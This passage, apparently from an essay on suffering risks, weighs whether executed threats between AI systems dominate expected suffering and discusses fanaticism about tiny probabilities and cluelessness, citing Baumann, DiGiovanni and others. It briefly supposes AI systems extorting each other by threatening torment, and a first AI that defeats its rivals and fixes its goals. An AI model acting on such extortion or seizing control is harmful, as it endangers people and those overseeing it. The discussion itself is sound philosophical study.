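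Suppose the only other source of suffering is mildly painful digital labor, with an intensity of 1, and there is a 10% chance that such labor will use 0.1% of all resources. Its expected suffering is then 0.0001. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Threats dominate | Threats don't dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of executed threats | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of resources they use | 1% | 0.01% |
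| Intensity | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected suffering from threats | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Expected suffering from other sources | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Threats' share of the total | 91% | 9% |

The two cases differ only in the share of resources, and that share may well be small when the intensity is high, since a threatener with great leverage doesn't need to use many resources. If system A threatens just enough to make system B comply, the threatened harm is only slightly worse for B than the concession, however efficient torment is. Carrying out a threat meant to extract 1% of all resources would then be about as bad, by B's values, as losing that 1%.

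This is one of the better arguments for the skeptic, but it depends on A threatening no more harm than necessary. If B thinks there is only a 10% chance that A will act, A has to threaten ten times as much harm as it would if B were certain. A may also threaten far more than it needs to because it is almost certain that B will give in. And someone who gives suffering more weight than B does would consider the harm worse than B does.

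The comparison also depends on how much suffering there would be otherwise. DiGiovanni points out that if no s-risk occurs, future people may eliminate familiar causes of suffering such as disease and poverty without any special effort now. Rare catastrophes would then make up a larger share of expected suffering, so an optimist about the rest of the future should find it easier to believe that executed threats dominate. If space fills up with wild animals or overworked digital minds, executed threats would have to be much worse, or much more likely, to dominate.

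Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) asks whether the worst futures in general account for most expected suffering, for example whether the worst 1% contribute more than half. Baumann suggests that the amount of suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as how well agents cooperate and what they value. The amount would then follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The share contributed by the worst 1% would depend on how widely the amount of suffering varies across futures.

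| Suffering in a future one standard deviation worse than the median | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|
| 2.7 times the median | 9% |
| 7.4 times the median | 37% |
| 20 times the median | 75% |

The share passes one half when the figure in the left column reaches about 10, but Baumann doesn't know how large that figure is. Deaths in war are heavily concentrated in the worst wars, which favors the idea that extremes dominate. Overall, though, Baumann finds only moderate support for that idea and thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialize.

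Even if the worst 1% of futures account for most expected suffering, executed threats may be only a small part of them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* makes this point with word frequencies. In a collection of American English texts, 0.27% of the different words make up half the text, but that is still 135 words. The worst futures might likewise include sadistic dictators, painful labor on a cosmic scale and causes nobody has thought of yet.

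### Should tiny probabilities decide anything?

Even if the probability of executed threats were one in a trillion, they could still account for most expected suffering if the assumed harm were large enough. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust expected-value reasoning altogether. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even the tiniest probability can outweigh a certainty if the stakes are high enough.

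Fanaticism is hard to avoid, though. Suppose you could either save 1,000 people from torment for certain or take a 99% chance of saving a million. The gamble seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a billion seems better still. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of people by 1,000, the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 steps and to less than 1 in 10^43 after 10,000. Anyone who accepts every step seems to end up preferring an almost hopeless gamble to saving the original 1,000 for certain.

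In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Timid theories permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

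Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. One problem with rejecting it is that choices may then depend on distant events they can't affect. For example, if the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, the value of doing more good depends on how much good there has already been. A charity might then need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between a safe project and a risky one.

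Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that fanatics face some of the same difficulties, and that people needn't worry too much about tiny probabilities of enormous value. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that rational people can have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

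A limit on how bad a future can be would stop tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes from dominating expected value. But *No easy eutopia* finds such a limit implausible. It would imply that in a future already close to the limit, adding any amount of torment could be worth it to gain something slightly good.

Another option is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. The result then depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the chance of executed threats is 1 in 1,000 but there are 20 equally likely kinds, each kind has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and someone who considered them separately would ignore them all.

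People who worry about executed threats can avoid this debate if the probability isn't tiny. In Bostrom's story about the mugger, Pascal puts the chance of magic powers at 1 in 10 quadrillion. An asteroid more than 10 kilometers wide hits Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Watching for such asteroids hardly seems fanatical. A 1 in 10,000 chance of executed threats would be much larger than either of these probabilities.

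The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability of s-risks is too high to ignore because they could happen in many independent ways, and because cruelty and indifference have already caused enormous suffering. This is a better argument for taking s-risks seriously in general than for worrying about executed threats. Including factory farming on a cosmic scale raises the probability that some s-risk occurs, but not the probability that one AI system carries out a threat against another. It also makes executed threats less likely to account for most expected suffering, because it adds expected suffering from another source.

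The lack of evidence for the 1 in 10,000 probability of executed threats is a more serious problem than its size. The asteroid figure comes from the history of impacts on Earth, but this one is invented. If the true probability were one in a billion, executed threats would contribute 0.01% of expected suffering in the first case in the table above, instead of 91%. Averaging such different guesses doesn't help much because most of the average can come from the highest guess, as in the earlier example with uncertain factors.

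### Could anyone reduce the risk?

Even if executed threats account for most expected suffering, it may not be possible to do much about them. Baumann notes that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent in them. In the case where threats account for 91% of expected suffering, suppose one project would reduce that suffering by 0.05% and another would reduce all other suffering by 1%. The second project would prevent about twice as much suffering.

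It may also be impossible to tell whether an action would raise or lower the risk. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about long-term effects cluelessness. For example, teaching AI systems to care about suffering could prevent a lot of painful digital labor, but it would also let others extort those systems by threatening to cause suffering. Better ways to make commitments credible would help with treaties but also with extortion. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by a certain amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is only 2% of what it would be if the project were sure to help, and it would be hard to justify an estimate of 51% rather than 49%.

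DiGiovanni replies that if the world is about to enter a state that will last a very long time, people can reduce s-risks without foreseeing millions of years of consequences. They only need to know which lasting states are more prone to s-risks and how to make the safer ones more likely. The first AI system that could defeat its rivals and keep its goals from changing might create such a state. People today could also try to put later generations, who will know more about the dangers, in a better position to prevent them. DiGiovanni accepts that it may still be very hard to tell which states are more dangerous.

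DiGiovanni also gives reasons why s-risks may be easier to reduce than other long-term risks. Few people work on them, so some of the best opportunities may still be available. Preventing s-risks from AI may also require only rough control over AI systems' goals, which is much less than full alignment requires. But these reasons are weaker for the conflict pathway if, as DiGiovanni expects, advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help. Work on such methods would then make a difference only in the minority of futures where the systems would not otherwise adopt them.

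DiGiovanni argues that reducing s-risks is a good choice for someone who is unsure which moral view is right, because people who disagree about what makes a future good mostly agree that vast torment is bad. *Convergence and Compromise* similarly recommends trying hard to prevent executed threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, because such threats matter on most of the moral views it considers.

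But people can agree that s-risks are bad without agreeing that preventing them should come first. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, may care more about human survival if s-risks are unlikely enough. MacAskill has argued that when people are unsure what matters, they should focus on preventing extinction so that later generations have time to find out. DiGiovanni answers that s-risks tend to occur in futures where human values no longer guide what happens, so preventing s-risks could help preserve later generations' chance to find out what matters, too.

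Baumann recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. The Center for Reducing Suffering favors giving considerable weight to broad measures, such as persuading more people to care about reducing suffering, because the risks that now seem most worrying may not be the worst. Broad measures are also less likely to be wasted if executed threats turn out to be unimportant.
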